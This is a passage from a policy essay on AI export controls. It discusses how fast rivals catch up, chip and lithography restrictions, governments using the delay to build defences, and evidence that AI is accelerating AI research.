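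That can still happen quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. The secret lasted four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 with its weights and a description of the training. Ho and colleagues treat reasoning models as a change of paradigm, so o1 was about as close to one of Bucy's breakthroughs as AI has come.

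### The leader moves too

A rival can improve without closing the gap, as with the Chinese labs described earlier. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect lets more people reach a given capability. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets everyone, including the leader, get more from the same budget.

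In the example above, the rival matches the leader's original model after 1.3 years with its 10 units of compute. By then, the leader's 100 units do what 1,000 would have done at the start. If both keep the same compute and share the same methods, the leader stays 1.3 years ahead indefinitely. The lead grows if the leader buys chips faster than the rival, as large AI companies have generally done compared with small ones.

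Once a capability is nearly as good as it can usefully be, the leader gains almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth very little. If the leader publishes a model's weights, the rival can use the model without training its own.

The value of a permanent lead depends on the kind of security the leader wants. In a direct contest, such as one side's hacking tools against the other's defences, staying a year ahead may be enough. A lead offers much less protection against someone using a model to design a biological weapon. The weapon would be just as deadly even if the leader had a better model, unless that model had already helped to produce a vaccine or some other defence. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field in which attackers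 may keep the advantage even when defenders have a stronger model.

### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that, because costs fall, governments cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce for long without increasingly intrusive control over computers and software. But they usually get a warning, because the capability appears first in a few expensive models. She calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences.

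In 2000, GAO had similarly recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it needed, since the United States could no longer stop other countries from getting the computing power. The department disagreed that this was necessary, and by 2006 the government still had not done it. A delay therefore doesn't produce defences by itself, and it can even make them seem less urgent. A Livermore laboratory analysis suggested as much when it warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

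Denial and adaptation can support each other, since restrictions on chips lengthen the buffer that Toner wants to use. How much a delay helps depends on how long a particular defence takes. With a delay of 1.3 years, software companies could repair most of the serious flaws that a new model finds, provided someone pays for the work and users install the patches. A government could probably make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. Replacing the control systems of a national power grid would take much longer, so only part of that work could be finished in time.

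Toner writes mainly about criminals and terrorists. A rival state is a harder case because it can build a military capability openly and improve it in response to what the other side does. Patching a hospital's network removes a target, but the rival's armed forces can still use the same model to plan operations.

### Tools, chips and models

"AI" covers several technologies that mature at very different speeds, so one rule will not suit them all.

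| Item | Can governments still control it? | Does the dangerous use still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | Yes, if the Netherlands agrees | Mostly, though older machines can make some advanced chips at a higher cost |
| The newest AI chips | Partly, given smuggling and rental | Yes for the largest training runs, no for many smaller military systems |
| Frontier models with secret weights | Yes, until a competitor matches them | Often only for months |
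| Older models with published weights | No | Any use these models can handle needs nothing newer |

Lithography is the slowest to mature. ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography from a laboratory idea into a production machine, and much of what they learned is in the heads of engineers at ASML and its suppliers. No other company sells a substitute. Bucy's panel would have recognised lithography as a technology to withhold strictly and for a long time.

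Chips mature faster, and a fixed threshold for them becomes outdated as the MTOPS limits did. The limit in the November 2026 rule on data centres equals about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips, but if the best chips keep doubling in speed about every 17 months, about 80 of the best chips would reach it in three years. If Congress bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, as the AI Overwatch Act would, at that rate those chips would be about half as fast as the newest ones when the ban could end. Whether they would then be safe to sell depends on what China could build with them, the assessment that GAO repeatedly requested but did not receive.

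The November rule avoids an old mistake by counting total computing power, so a customer can't escape it by combining many weaker chips. But this works only while the chips are in a building subject to American law.

Models mature fastest. A frontier model may be revolutionary in Bucy's sense when its developer finishes it but only useful a year later. Withholding it could be worthwhile during that year, for example while defenders repair the flaws it has found. No one can control access to an older model whose weights have been published, and restricting similar American models mostly sends customers to it.

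Pooling also becomes less risky as a technology ages. In an earlier example, a coalition of five had a 14% chance of leaking a shared secret in a year. If the secret gives the coalition a two-year lead, the expected loss is 3.4 months of lead. If the rival will find the answer in six months anyway, the expected loss is less than one month. A leader can therefore start with a few careful allies and add others as the secret loses its value, so long as it adds them before they have bought or built something else, since after that it would have little to offer them except the next model.

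### If AI speeds up AI research

The argument so far supports withholding young technologies from rivals and relaxing the restrictions as those technologies mature. Advanced AI could be an exception. If it makes its owner much better at developing AI, a short lead could grow, which would make withholding it more valuable.

There is now some evidence of such a speed-up. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Ho and colleagues had already found that progress across many tests nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, so the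 speed-up METR found looks like a second acceleration, although the two studies measure different things.

Suppose the leader is one step ahead and both sides advance one step a year. AI then doubles the leader's speed. After a year the leader has taken two more steps and the rival one, so the lead has grown to two steps. The rival has now reached the point where the leader sped up. If it speeds up too, it can cover those two steps in a year. The leader is still one year ahead, but a one-year lead is now two steps instead of one.

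If the rival can't speed up, the lead grows by another step every year. A shortage of chips could keep the rival from speeding up, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. Pilz and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023 that developers with the most compute could deploy the most automated researchers and use them to become even more efficient. Restrictions on chips would then slow the rival's research as well as its training runs.

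But faster research also more quickly reduces the compute needed to match old capabilities. If methods improved twice as fast, that compute would fall 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a given model in eight months instead of 1.3 years. The rival would still need to learn the methods. Faster research therefore makes know-how more important to protect, which is close to what Bucy's panel said about factories. Anthropic seems to agree. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

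METR studied one company, and AI does best at well-specified tasks. Five days after METR's assessment, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which gives reasons to expect a less dramatic outcome. They accept that AI is improving quickly and may automate much of AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect people and organisations to adapt much more slowly than the models improve, which would limit how much power a better model gives its owner. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence, so their position is closer to Toner's than to that of advocates of stricter denial.

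The disagreement is about how a lead in models turns into a lead in power. A computer can check whether an attack on a piece of software works, or whether a new training method gives better results, so an early advantage in those fields could bring gains within months. It is harder to check whether an army has reorganised well around AI, so a rival that gets the same model two years later might still be the first to use it properly.
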